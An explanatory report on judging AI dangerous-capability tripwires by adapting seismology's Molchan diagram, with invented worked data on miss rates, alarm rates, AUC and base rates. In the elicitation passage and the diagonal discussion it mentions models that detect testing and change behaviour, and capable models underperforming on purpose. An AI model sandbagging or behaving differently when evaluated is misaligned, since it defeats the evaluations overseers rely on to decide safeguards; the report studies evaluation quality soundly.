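# Judging dangerous-capability tripwires for AI by miss rate against alarm rate

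## What is a capability tripwire, and what counts as a miss or an alarm?

A capability tripwire is a threshold on a test of what an AI model can do. A developer sets the threshold in advance and promises a specific response, such as tighter security or a delayed release, if a model's score reaches it. The tests cover abilities that could contribute to very large harms, like helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems.

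A tripwire fails if a dangerous model scores below the threshold and is released with ordinary precautions, or if a harmless model reaches the threshold and triggers expensive precautions unnecessarily. Lowering the threshold makes the first failure rarer and the second more common. Seismologists met the same problem in judging earthquake predictions, and one of their tools for it is the Molchan diagram, which plots the share of earthquakes that a prediction method misses against the share of time (or of space and time) that it keeps under alarm. The diagram can be applied to AI tripwires by replacing stretches of time with models, but most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as a miss or an alarm.

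### Thresholds and the responses they trigger

The tests behind a tripwire are called dangerous-capability evaluations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses them. Researchers assemble tasks that represent a kind of misuse and try to get the model to score highly on them. If the model still scores low, they argue that it lacks the ability and needs no special precautions. This argument works only if they have first defined the level of ability at which misuse becomes possible and matched it to a specific score.

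In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. OpenAI must then hold the model under security controls of a specified standard, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. At the next level up, "Critical", OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. This wording dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company is rewriting the framework.

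Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" that OpenAI has set beforehand. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can find that the model has reached the capability level, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean probing by human experts or a study in a biology laboratory. The group considers all the evidence and doesn't have to follow the score. The alarm could therefore mean either the score reaching its threshold or the group's finding. Here it means the score reaching its threshold, because only the score has a threshold that we can raise or lower to see what would have happened. Whatever the group does next is part of the response.

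METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the first pilot followed that September. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) made tripwires central to what he called if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays if it has to. He sketched six candidate tripwires and gave criteria for choosing them. One criterion was a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He noted that companies had published their own thresholds with little explanation of how they arrived at them.

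Karnofsky uses "tripwire" to mean the capability itself. This report uses it to mean the threshold on the score, because its question is how often the score fails to reflect the capability.

More developers have published policies since then, but the policies have not converged. METR counted twelve developers with published policies, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), citing METR's count, puts the number with capability thresholds at nine. The April 2026 edition of Google's policy has a tier of "tracked" levels below its "critical" levels and an alert threshold just short of each critical level, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). In cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI has a "Critical" level with no counterpart at Google, and that Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no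 threshold. The same model could therefore cross a tripwire at one company but not at another.

### The capability and the score that stands in for it

The important question is whether a model would really help someone build a weapon, but before release an AI developer can measure only a score on a proxy. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two biology results that show how much the two can differ. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In the other, a trial in which 153 people did the laboratory work found no significant effect of AI on completing its several stages. A tripwire on protocol writing might well have raised an alarm when one on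 laboratory work would not have. The laboratory trial does not prove that AI gave no help, since a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and it used models from mid-2025. But it does show that success at writing a protocol is weak evidence that someone can complete the laboratory work.

A model can also score high for reasons unrelated to its ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training, so its staff built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor. Experts also watched it find previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. These results supported the alarming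 ExploitBench score, which could not have ruled out contamination on its own.

Developers worry more about errors in the other direction, where a test understates what a model can do. A test shows only what testers manage to bring out, and trying to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation. OpenAI tests with the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses, but still treats any single result as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. A model might also do worse on purpose. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) notes that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

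Checking whether a tripwire got a model right requires a reference study, slower and more trusted than the test, to decide whether the model had the capability. The closest thing in the policy literature is Karnofsky's proposed "limit eval", the hardest relevant evaluation that anyone could in principle run. His example is a model that walks an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky concedes that a model could do well even on this and still add little real-world danger, though he thinks one should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. A miss rate is always measured against some reference study, so that study's mistakes carry over into it.

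### Four outcomes and five rates

Once each model has a score and a verdict, the results fit in a two-by-two table. A *unit* is anything a tripwire can flag, normally one model tested for one capability. An *event* is a unit that has the dangerous capability. An *alarm* is a flag on a unit whose score reaches the threshold. "Harmless" below means only that the unit lacks the dangerous capability.

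| | Event | Harmless unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | *a* (hit) | *b* (false alarm) |
| **No alarm** | *c* (miss) | *d* (correct silence) |

The letters stand for counts, and *N* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* is the number of units. These counts define five ratios.

| Quantity | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, ν | *c* / (*a* + *c*) | share of events that raised no alarm |
| Alarm rate, τ | (*a* + *b*) / *N* | share of all units that raised an alarm |
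| False-positive rate, *f* | *b* / (*b* + *d*) | share of harmless units that raised an alarm |
| Base rate, π | (*a* + *c*) / *N* | share of all units that are events |
| Precision | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | share of alarms that are events |

The alarm rate and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse. The false-positive rate counts only mistakes, whereas the alarm rate counts every flag, including the ones that were right. The two connect through the base rate:

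τ = π(1 − ν) + (1 − π)*f*

The first term covers flagged events, and the second covers flagged harmless units. Suppose half of all models are events, and a tripwire catches all of them while also flagging a tenth of the harmless models. Its false-positive rate is 10%, but its alarm rate is 0.5 + 0.05, or 55%. A tripwire with no misses and no false alarms has an alarm rate equal to the base rate. A high alarm rate therefore doesn't prove that a tripwire is prone to false alarms, since many models may be dangerous.

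OpenAI writes that it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall", meaning few wasted alarms and few misses. Recall is the share of events that the test catches, or 1 − ν. OpenAI sets no target figure for precision or recall in its account of how it evaluates models. Readers can't calculate either one from a list of scores and thresholds, because they would also need the reference study's verdict, whereas they can calculate the alarm rate from the flags alone.

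### Why the event is a capability and not a harm

We cannot judge a tripwire by whether the model goes on to cause a disaster, which is roughly how earthquake forecasters judge their predictions. The most obvious reason is that waiting for the data would be too dangerous. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Shah and colleagues note that with harms on this scale, one cannot first watch them happen and then decide what to do. And if no such harm has occurred, the miss rate is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

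Waiting to see whether harm occurs would not help either, because a tripwire exists to trigger precautions, and precautions change the outcome. Suppose a test correctly flags a model as able to guide a novice to a weapon, the developer locks the model down, and no attack takes place. The harm definition would count this correct alarm as false, so more effective safeguards would make the tripwire look less accurate.

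Harm also depends on more than the model. CSIS pictures an actor climbing a ladder towards a gate, with some rungs already in place (money, expertise, materials) and some that AI can add. The same model might get a trained expert through the gate and leave a beginner far below. Harm also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for a model whose files anyone can download. A capability test score doesn't reflect any of these factors, so it would be unfair to fault the test for failing to predict them.

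There is a reasonable case for defining thresholds by expected harm instead. Google words its cyber threshold in terms of additional expected harm, and Anterola and colleagues argue that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm because it is what society cares about and would let outsiders compare companies. They calculate it by multiplying the number of attack attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. In the cyber case, they describe their inputs as priors that they calibrated themselves for illustration. For biology, they judged the evidence too thin to yield a figure. A calculation of this kind can help decide which level of capability deserves a tripwire, but whether a given model is above that level still depends on what the model can do.

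Whether a model "has the capability" depends on who is using it and what the comparison is. OpenAI specifies a novice and the tools available in 2021, while Rijo notes that Google measures uplift against a baseline with no generative AI. If the baseline changes, some units stop being events even though the models and their scores stay the same. The definition of an event therefore has to name the actor, the task and the baseline before anybody looks at the scores.

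### Why the choice of unit matters

A laboratory trains a large base model, saves versions along the way (checkpoints), adjusts some of them for particular uses and releases several under related names, so its models aren't clearly separate from one another. Rijo reports that Google counts checkpoints and versions as the same model if their base capabilities come from the same foundational training run. OpenAI's framework is based on deployments instead. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, updates that turn out unexpectedly capable, and big enough changes to the conditions of an existing release, such as letting users train the model further. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it also tests a checkpoint during development.

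These rules give different counts, and so different rates, for the same history. Suppose a laboratory trains six models over 24 months. Four lack the capability, and the laboratory releases each of them once. In month 11 it trains a model that has the capability but scores below the threshold, and it releases that model once. In month 17 it trains a second model with the capability. This one reaches the threshold, and the laboratory releases six versions of it, all flagged and with safeguards. One can count training runs, releases or months. A month counts as an event if the laboratory holds any model with the capability, and as an alarm month if any alarm is in effect.

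| Unit (invented data) | Units | Events | Misses | Miss rate | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 6 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 17% |
| Release | 11 | 7 | 1 | 14% | 55% |
| Month | 24 | 14 | 6 | 43% | 33% |

The tripwire is the same in each row. The 14% miss rate is misleadingly low because it counts one success six times. Versions of one model are so similar that a test that catches one will almost certainly catch the rest, so six such catches provide little more evidence than one. This dependence between events is called clustering, and it means a company could improve its miss rate simply by releasing more variants of a model it had already flagged.

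Counting by month shows delay, in this case the six months between the first dangerous model and the first alarm. But it hides the earlier model's continued use without safeguards, because every month from month 17 on counts as a hit. For most purposes, one model tested for one capability is a better unit because it matches the decision a developer faces. When several versions share a training run, Google's rule is a sensible way to keep near-copies from inflating the count, but it needs an exception for a version that has since gained real ability through further training or better tools.

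### Where the diagram comes from, and what changes when it leaves seismology

The diagram is named after G. Molchan, a mathematician who sought, in a series of papers from the 1990s onwards, to give the earthquake predictions of that period a probabilistic basis. Molchan and Keilis-Borok (2008) restate the basic scheme in *Earthquake Prediction*. Time is divided into short intervals, and at the start of each the forecaster uses the available information to decide whether to declare an alarm. At the end, one records the share of target earthquakes that struck outside an alarm and the share of time spent under alarm.

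In the same year, Zechar and Jordan (2008) turned the diagram into a general testing method in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*. Their method uses an alarm function, a score that ranks places and times from most to least threatening. Each cut-off on the score gives one set of alarms, and the full range of cut-offs gives a curve. From the area above the curve they computed an area skill score, whose expected value is one half for random alarms. They also insisted on a reference model, a simple predictor that a serious method ought to beat. They tried the method on a ten-year experiment in predicting California earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above, where neither of two elaborate forecasts did significantly better than a smoothed map of past earthquakes. For AI models, the test score serves as the alarm function.

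Tripwires are judged on alarm rate as well as miss rate because anyone can avoid misses by always raising an alarm. A forecaster who declares a permanent alarm never misses an earthquake, and a laboratory that flags every model never misses a dangerous one, but these alarms provide no information about when an earthquake will happen or which models are dangerous. Molchan and Keilis-Borok call this the pessimistic strategy, with a miss rate (ν) of 0 and an alarm rate (τ) of 1. The optimistic strategy never declares an alarm and misses every event. Random guessing lands, on average, on the diagonal between the two, ν + τ = 1. For example, if you flag 30% of units at random, you can expect to catch 30% of the events. Only a result below that line shows skill.

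One could put the false-positive rate on the axis instead, which gives essentially the ROC curve used in medical testing, turned upside down. Molchan and Keilis-Borok note that people use both names for what is, in their setting, the same curve. Earthquakes take up so little time that the share of all time under alarm and the share of quiet time under alarm hardly differ. For AI models, the two rates can differ widely, as the 10% and 55% above show. The alarm rate has two practical advantages here. Every alarm brings precautions and their cost, whether or not it was right. And an outsider who knows which models a laboratory tested and which it flagged can compute the alarm rate without knowing which were dangerous.

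Dangerous capabilities in AI models differ from earthquakes in two ways. An earthquake is over in minutes, while a model that has a capability normally keeps it, and its successors usually have it too. An alarm on a model also seldom clears. A deep dive might overturn it, but ordinary retesting with better elicitation tends to raise the estimate of the model's ability. In Molchan's scheme, by contrast, the forecaster decides afresh in every interval whether to raise an alarm, and Molchan and Keilis-Borok even consider a penalty for each switch on or off.

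This persistence distorts the rates most when they are counted by month. If the invented laboratory above trains nothing for another year and the alarm stays on, the miss rate falls from 43% to 23% and the alarm rate rises from 33% to 56%, even though nobody has tested anything in that time. Counting by model avoids this distortion because each model is counted only once.

None of the company frameworks and AI safety papers named above presents a Molchan diagram for a capability tripwire. Applying seismologists' method for scoring alarms to AI developers' work on what their alarms should detect is an argument built from both literatures, and it has to be justified as one.

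## How is the curve built and read?

Drawing a Molchan diagram for a tripwire requires each unit's rank by score and whether the reference study found it to be an event. The curve starts with the threshold above the highest score, where the tripwire flags nothing and misses every event, so τ = 0 and ν = 1. The threshold then moves down the ranking, flagging one more unit at a time, and each step adds a point at the new values of τ and ν. The curve ends when the tripwire flags everything, at τ = 1 and ν = 0. Seismologists call the path between these two ends a Molchan trajectory.

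Each step moves the point to the right by 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of units. If the newly flagged unit is an event, the point also drops by one divided by the number of events; otherwise it stays at the same height. The curve therefore depends only on the order of the units, so a one-mark gap between the top two models gives the same curve as a fifty-mark gap.

### Twenty invented models

In this invented example, a developer has tested 20 models for one capability, and a reference study has found that five of them have it. Ranked by score, the five came 1st, 2nd, 4th, 7th and 12th. The base rate is 5/20, or 0.25. Each step to the right is 1/20, or 0.05, and each drop is 1/5, or 0.20.

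| Models flagged (invented data) | Events caught | Alarm rate τ | Miss rate ν | 1 − τ − ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

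If the developer flags the top four models, it misses two of the five events, a miss rate of 0.40. Lowering the threshold to include the fifth and sixth models adds two alarms but catches no more events, so the curve is flat there. Including the seventh model catches an event and lowers the miss rate to 0.20. The twelfth model is the last event, so every alarm after it is false. With hindsight, the only thresholds worth using are those that fall exactly on an event. The developer can't know which those are when it sets the threshold, because the reference study comes later.

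Flat stretches turn up in real trajectories too. Biondini and Gasperini (2023), in *Comparison between alarm-based and probability-based earthquake forecasting methods*, divided Italy into 177 squares and tested three methods on the 27 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more there between 2012 and 2021. They raised an alarm in a square whenever the expected rate of earthquakes passed a fixed threshold, and drew the curve by making the alarms last longer instead of lowering the threshold. With six-hour alarms, EEPAS, a method that treats small earthquakes as possible precursors of larger ones, caught 14 of the 27 earthquakes while keeping about 8% of space and time under alarm. With ten-year alarms, that share rose to about 21%, but EEPAS still caught 14. The other 13 struck in squares where the expected rate had not yet passed the threshold, so there was no alarm to lengthen.

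That curve also stops well short of the lower right corner. A curve drawn by lowering the threshold always reaches that corner, because a low enough threshold flags everything. Readers of a Molchan diagram should therefore check which setting its makers varied.

A test with few tasks will often give several models the same score, and no threshold can separate them. Tied models should therefore be flagged together, with one straight line joining the points before and after the tie. If the 5th, 6th and 7th models had tied, the curve would run straight from (0.20, 0.40) to (0.35, 0.20). Ordering the tied models so that the event comes first would make the test look better than it is.

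A spreadsheet can handle the arithmetic. For earthquake forecasts, pyCSEP is an open-source alternative. Biondini and Gasperini noted in 2023 that it lacked tests for alarm-based methods, but Graham, Bayona and colleagues list them among its recent additions in *Forecast Evaluation with New Features and Regional Applications* (2024). Notation varies between papers. Molchan writes *n* for the miss rate, while some recent papers use ν for the share of earthquakes caught, which is one minus the miss rate.

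### The diagonal and the floor

The curve runs from the corner where the tripwire never raises an alarm to the corner where it always does. The diagonal between them, ν + τ = 1, shows the average result of raising alarms at random. Random alarms on seven of the 20 models would catch 1.75 of the five events on average, while the tripwire catches four with the same number of alarms.

The vertical distance from the diagonal down to the curve measures this advantage. It equals 1 − τ − ν (the last column of the table), or the share of events caught minus the share of units flagged. With seven models flagged, it is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, the largest value on this curve. *Integrating b-Value and Background Seismicity Rate for Spatial Earthquake Forecasting* (Mousavi, Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity the probability difference and sets the threshold where it is largest. This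 choice gives a percentage point of misses the same weight as a percentage point of alarms. In the invented data, one missed event therefore counts as much as four alarms, regardless of the consequences of each.

A single random ordering will seldom land exactly on the diagonal, and with only five events it can fall far from it, so seismologists add significance tests. A curve clearly *above* the diagonal means that events tend to score lower than harmless units, so the score carries information but ranks the two in the wrong order. For a tripwire this would be worrying in itself, since one explanation would be that the most capable models were underperforming on purpose.

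There is also a floor that no curve can cross. Each alarm catches at most one event, so the number of events caught can't exceed the number of alarms. In symbols, π(1 − ν) ≤ τ, which rearranges to

ν ≥ 1 − τ/π

A perfect detector ranks all the events first. Its curve falls in a straight line from (0, 1) to (π, 0), then follows the horizontal axis. In the invented data, it reaches a miss rate of zero at τ = 0.25. No detector can reach the origin, where there are no misses and no alarms, if there are any events.

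Seismologists can usually ignore this floor, because earthquakes are so rare that a perfect method would land almost on the origin, but it matters to AI developers if many of their models are dangerous. With a base rate of 0.25, a developer that has the staff and money to safeguard only 10% of its models will miss at least 60% of the events, however good its test is. A poor miss rate may therefore be partly due to too few alarms. With four models flagged, the invented tripwire misses 40% of events, but 20 of those percentage points were unavoidable, because four alarms can catch at most four of the five events.

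### The area above the curve

Curves are awkward to compare, so each can be reduced to a single number, such as Zechar and Jordan's area skill score, which runs from 0 (perfect lack of skill) to 1 (perfect skill). The score is the area above the curve, which equals the average share of events caught as the alarm rate runs from 0 to 1.

With a short list of models, the result depends on how one joins the points. One option is to draw steps, keeping the miss rate level until the next unit is fully flagged and then dropping it straight down. Each event then adds a strip one fifth of the square high, stretching from the event's position to the right-hand edge. For events at τ = 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, the area is

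(0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.65 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.74

The other option is to join the points with straight lines. Every drop becomes a slope, which adds a triangle 0.05 wide and 0.20 high. Five such triangles add 0.025, raising the area to 0.765.

Straight lines are the right choice here because they give random alarms an expected score of exactly 0.5. In a random order of 20 models, an event's average rank is 10.5. Steps would give an expected score of 1 − 10.5/20 = 0.475, so a test with no skill would appear slightly worse than random. All areas from here on use straight lines. The choice hardly matters for a forecast over continuous time, where an event takes up no width. *The Area Skill Score Statistic for Evaluating Earthquake Predictability Experiments* (Zechar and Jordan, 2010) gives exact formulas for the scores of unskilled predictors in that continuous case, and uses simulation for regions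 divided into cells.

The floor also limits the area. Even a perfect detector's score is reduced by the area of the triangle between the upper left corner, the origin and the point (π, 0), which is π/2. Its score is therefore 1 − π/2, or 0.875 in the invented data. The worst possible detector, which ranks every event last, scores π/2, or 0.125. The invented tripwire's score of 0.765 is only 0.11 below the highest possible score on these models, so a reader who takes 1 for a perfect score will underrate it.

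The area adds less than one might expect to the information given by the largest gap below the diagonal. Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, doubles the area and subtracts 1 so that random alarms score 0. He shows that if the largest vertical gap is *H*, this rescaled area must lie between *H* and *H*(2 − *H*). In the invented data *H* is 0.45, which gives a range of 0.45 to 0.70, and the rescaled area is 0.53. Molchan concludes that the area is unstable when events are few, because the largest gap is also unstable then.

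His proof assumes a convex curve, one without dents, but the invented curve has them, for instance between the fourth and seventh models. In theory a developer could smooth out this dent by always flagging the top four models and flagging the next three only if a coin lands heads. On average that gives τ = 0.275 and ν = 0.30, which lies below the measured curve. But a coin toss is a poor way to decide on safeguards. In a list this short, a dent may also be just an accident of the order, which is a reason not to read much into the curve's exact shape.

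Published scores also come on different scales. Mohammadigheymasi, Mousavi and Pombo (2026), in *ANADEF*, report an area skill score of 0.69 for a forecast in the Zagros mountains of Iran, on a scale where random alarms score 0. On Zechar and Jordan's scale, 0.69 would be a much weaker result.

### How it relates to ROC and precision–recall curves

The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the share of events caught against the false-positive rate *f*. The identity τ = π(1 − ν) + (1 − π)*f* converts between *f* and the alarm rate τ, which is the horizontal axis of the miss-rate curve.

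With seven models flagged, the tripwire has raised three false alarms among 15 harmless models, so *f* is 0.20. The identity gives an alarm rate of 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.35, which matches seven flagged models out of 20.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen event outscores a randomly chosen harmless model. The invented data contain 5 × 15 = 75 pairs of an event and a harmless model. The events at ranks 1 and 2 each outscore all 15 harmless models. The event at rank 4 outscores 14 of them, the one at rank 7 outscores 12, and the one at rank 12 outscores 8. The event therefore scores higher in 64 of the 75 pairs, so the AUC is 64/75, or about 0.853.

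The Molchan area adds up the share of events caught over every small increase in τ. By the identity, each increase in τ consists of π times the increase in the share caught plus (1 − π) times the increase in *f*. Adding up the share caught over its own increases from 0 to 1 gives 1/2, and adding it up over the increases in *f* gives the AUC. So

area = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC

which here is 0.125 + 0.75 × 64/75 = 0.765. One can also read the formula backwards. The AUC is the Molchan area rescaled so that the worst possible ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1.

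The Molchan area therefore changes with the base rate even when the test ranks models equally well. With an AUC of 0.853, the area is 0.85 if 1% of models are events and 0.68 if half are. A difference like this between a test for cyber capabilities and one for biology, for example, could come entirely from their base rates. The AUC is safer for comparing groups of models with different base rates.

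When events are rare, the two curves nearly coincide. The identity gives τ − *f* = π(1 − ν − *f*), so the alarm rate and the false-positive rate never differ by more than π. The maximum gap is one percentage point at a base rate of 1% and 50 points at a base rate of 50%. Even for rare events, the gap can be large relative to the false-positive rate near the left-hand edge. If 1% of models are events and a test catches 80% of them while flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones, the alarm rate is about 0.9%, nine times the false-positive rate.

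For earthquakes, Molchan obtains the ROC curve as a limit by dividing time into ever shorter intervals, so that the share of intervals containing an earthquake shrinks towards zero. A list of models can't be subdivided this way. If five of a laboratory's 20 models are dangerous, the dangerous share is fixed at a quarter.

Other fields use the Molchan diagram with its vertical axis flipped, so that it shows the share of events caught instead of the share missed. Marketing analysts plot the share of buyers reached against the share of customers contacted and call it a lift chart. Banks rank borrowers by risk and plot the share of defaults against the share of borrowers. Vuk and Curk work out how the area under a lift chart relates to the area under the ROC curve for machine-learning classifiers.

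The precision–recall curve is a third way to present the same ranking. In terms of τ and ν,

precision = π(1 − ν)/τ

| Models flagged (invented data) | False-positive rate *f* | Recall 1 − ν | Precision | Probability gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

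A point on the Molchan diagram isn't enough to calculate precision, because neither coordinate gives the base rate. To recover the four hits, three false alarms, one miss and 12 correct silences behind a tripwire at (0.35, 0.20), a reader also needs the base rate and the number of models.

Precision is an average over all the alarms. When a developer is considering a slightly lower threshold, it is often more useful to know what fraction of the *additional* alarms would be right. This fraction is the steepness of the curve multiplied by the base rate. Between the fourth and seventh models, the curve falls by 0.20 while moving 0.15 to the right, a steepness of 1.33. Multiplying by the base rate gives 0.33, which matches the one event among the three added models. Between the seventh and twelfth models, the fraction is 0.20.

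Gertsik, Kelbert and Krichevets (2013), in *Earthquake forecasting*, estimate the probability of an earthquake for each band of values of a warning sign. They take all the cells of space and time where the sign fell within a band and calculate the share that contained an earthquake. They warn that these estimates are rough because most bands contain few events or none. Estimates from five events spread over 20 models are rough for the same reason.

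### Probability gain, and why it explodes

The last column of the table gives the probability gain:

*G* = (1 − ν)/τ

The gain, *G*, is the share of events caught divided by the share that the same number of random alarms would catch on average. On the diagram, it is the steepness of a straight line from the upper left corner to a point. Biondini and Gasperini draw such lines on their diagrams for gains of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, so that readers can see which ones the trajectory crosses. Precision is the base rate, π, times the gain, and since precision can't exceed 1, the gain can't exceed 1/π. In the invented data that ceiling is 4, and the tripwire reaches it with its first two alarms.

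A low base rate raises the maximum possible gain, but the gain becomes very unstable as the alarm rate τ approaches zero, because it then depends entirely on whether one or two units happen to be events. Suppose there are five events among 1,000 models. If the top-scoring model is an event, one alarm catches a fifth of all events at an alarm rate of 0.001, so the gain is 200. If that model had instead ranked second, behind a non-event, the gain from one alarm would be 0. This swap changes the area skill score by only 0.0002.

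A method with a high gain can also miss many events. Mousavi and colleagues ranked parts of the Alborz region in northern Iran by their background rate of earthquakes, and found gains of 5 to 6 at alarm rates below 0.10. The share of earthquakes caught is the gain times the alarm rate, so the method caught less than 60% of them at those settings. Their best combined forecast caught 81–83% with 36–43% of the region under alarm, a gain of only about 2. Most people responsible for a dangerous model would prefer the second setting. The gain also jumped at around magnitude 5.1, which Mousavi and colleagues attributed to a cluster of earthquakes that happened to fall in high-rate cells.

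The gain is more informative when two methods catch the same share of events. In the Zagros study, Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues caught 92.7% of 55 earthquakes with about 38% of the area under alarm, using the background rate alone. Adding a second indicator, related to stress in the rock, reduced the area under alarm to about 28% and raised the gain from 2.4 to 3.3, with no additional misses. However, they chose their thresholds on the same earthquakes they used for scoring, and they say the figures describe past data, not performance on new earthquakes.

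### When two curves cross

Suppose the developer runs a second test for the same capability on the same 20 models. Test A, the original, has events at ranks 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12. Test B has harmless models at ranks 1 and 2 and all five events at ranks 3 to 7. These results are also invented.

| Models flagged (invented data) | Alarm rate τ | Miss rate, test A | Miss rate, test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
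| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Test B has the larger area, 0.775 against 0.765. Yet if the developer can handle no more than four alarms, test A is clearly better, because it catches three events where test B catches two. With two alarms, test A catches two events and test B none. The curves meet at five alarms. Beyond that test B does better, catching every event with seven alarms, while test A needs 12.

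Neither test is better overall. The area averages over all alarm rates from 0 to 1, so it can favour a test for its performance at rates that no developer would accept. The AUC has the same weakness, and on the same 20 models it always ranks two tests in the same order as the Molchan area. The difference of 0.01 is also tiny, equal to what the area gains when one event moves up by one place.

One remedy is to compute the area only up to τ, the highest alarm rate the developer would accept. Biondini and Gasperini give a formula that averages the share of events caught over alarm rates from 0 to τ. Random alarms then have an expected score of τ/2 instead of 1/2. With τ at 0.20, test A scores 0.325 and a perfect detector would score 0.40. Test B scores 0.10, the expected score of random alarms, although its area over the full curve is larger than test A's.

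A partial area, computed over a shortened range, ignores where the remaining events fall. Biondini and Gasperini report that Zechar and Jordan advised using the full range for testing hypotheses, since the test tends to gain power as the range widens. Still, seismologists sometimes report results for only part of the curve. *Earthquake forecasts for the CSEP Japan experiment based on the RI algorithm* compares two statistical forecasts for California with the official US hazard map, and reports that both did significantly better where the miss rate was between 0 and 0.5.

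For a tripwire, the relevant range depends on how many alarms the developer can act on and how many misses it can tolerate. The developer should write down both limits before it sees the curves. If it picks the range afterwards, it can choose one that makes either test look better.

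## What does an alarm mean when dangerous models are rare, or common?

When a tripwire flags a model, the developer wants to know how likely it is that the model really is dangerous. That chance is the tripwire's precision, and its formula is a case of Bayes' rule. One takes the chance that a dangerous model raises an alarm, multiplies it by the base rate, and divides by the alarm rate:

precision = π(1 − ν)/τ

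The invented tripwire with its threshold at the seventh of 20 models misses 20% of events (ν = 0.20) and flags 20% of harmless models (*f* = 0.20). The table keeps both rates fixed and changes only the base rate, π.

| Base rate π (invented data) | Alarm rate τ | Precision | Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous | Gap below diagonal, 1 − τ − ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.21 | 4% | 0.3% | 0.59 |
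| 5% | 0.23 | 17% | 1.3% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.35 | 57% | 8% | 0.45 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 86% | 27% | 0.24 |

The test separates dangerous from harmless models equally well in every row, but an alarm is probably false in the first row and probably right in the last. From the first row to the last, the point on the diagram moves right along the line ν = 0.20 towards the diagonal. The gap below the diagonal equals (1 − π)(1 − ν − *f*), so it shrinks in proportion to the share of harmless models. Someone who compared the first and last points without knowing the base rates would conclude the test had got much worse.

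An alarm multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by (1 − ν)/*f*, which here is 4. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and an alarm raises them to 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. A second alarm from a test with the same error rates raises the probability to 14%, and a third raises it to 39%. These figures hold only if the tests' errors are independent. If a model saw the answers to all three tests in training, the second and third alarms add almost no information. A deep dive of the kind OpenAI describes, with experts probing the model, is more useful here than another set of similar questions.

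### The base-rate fallacy

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they mistake a test's accuracy for the chance that its alarm is right. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), a computer security paper, is the classic statement of the problem for alarm systems. It begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

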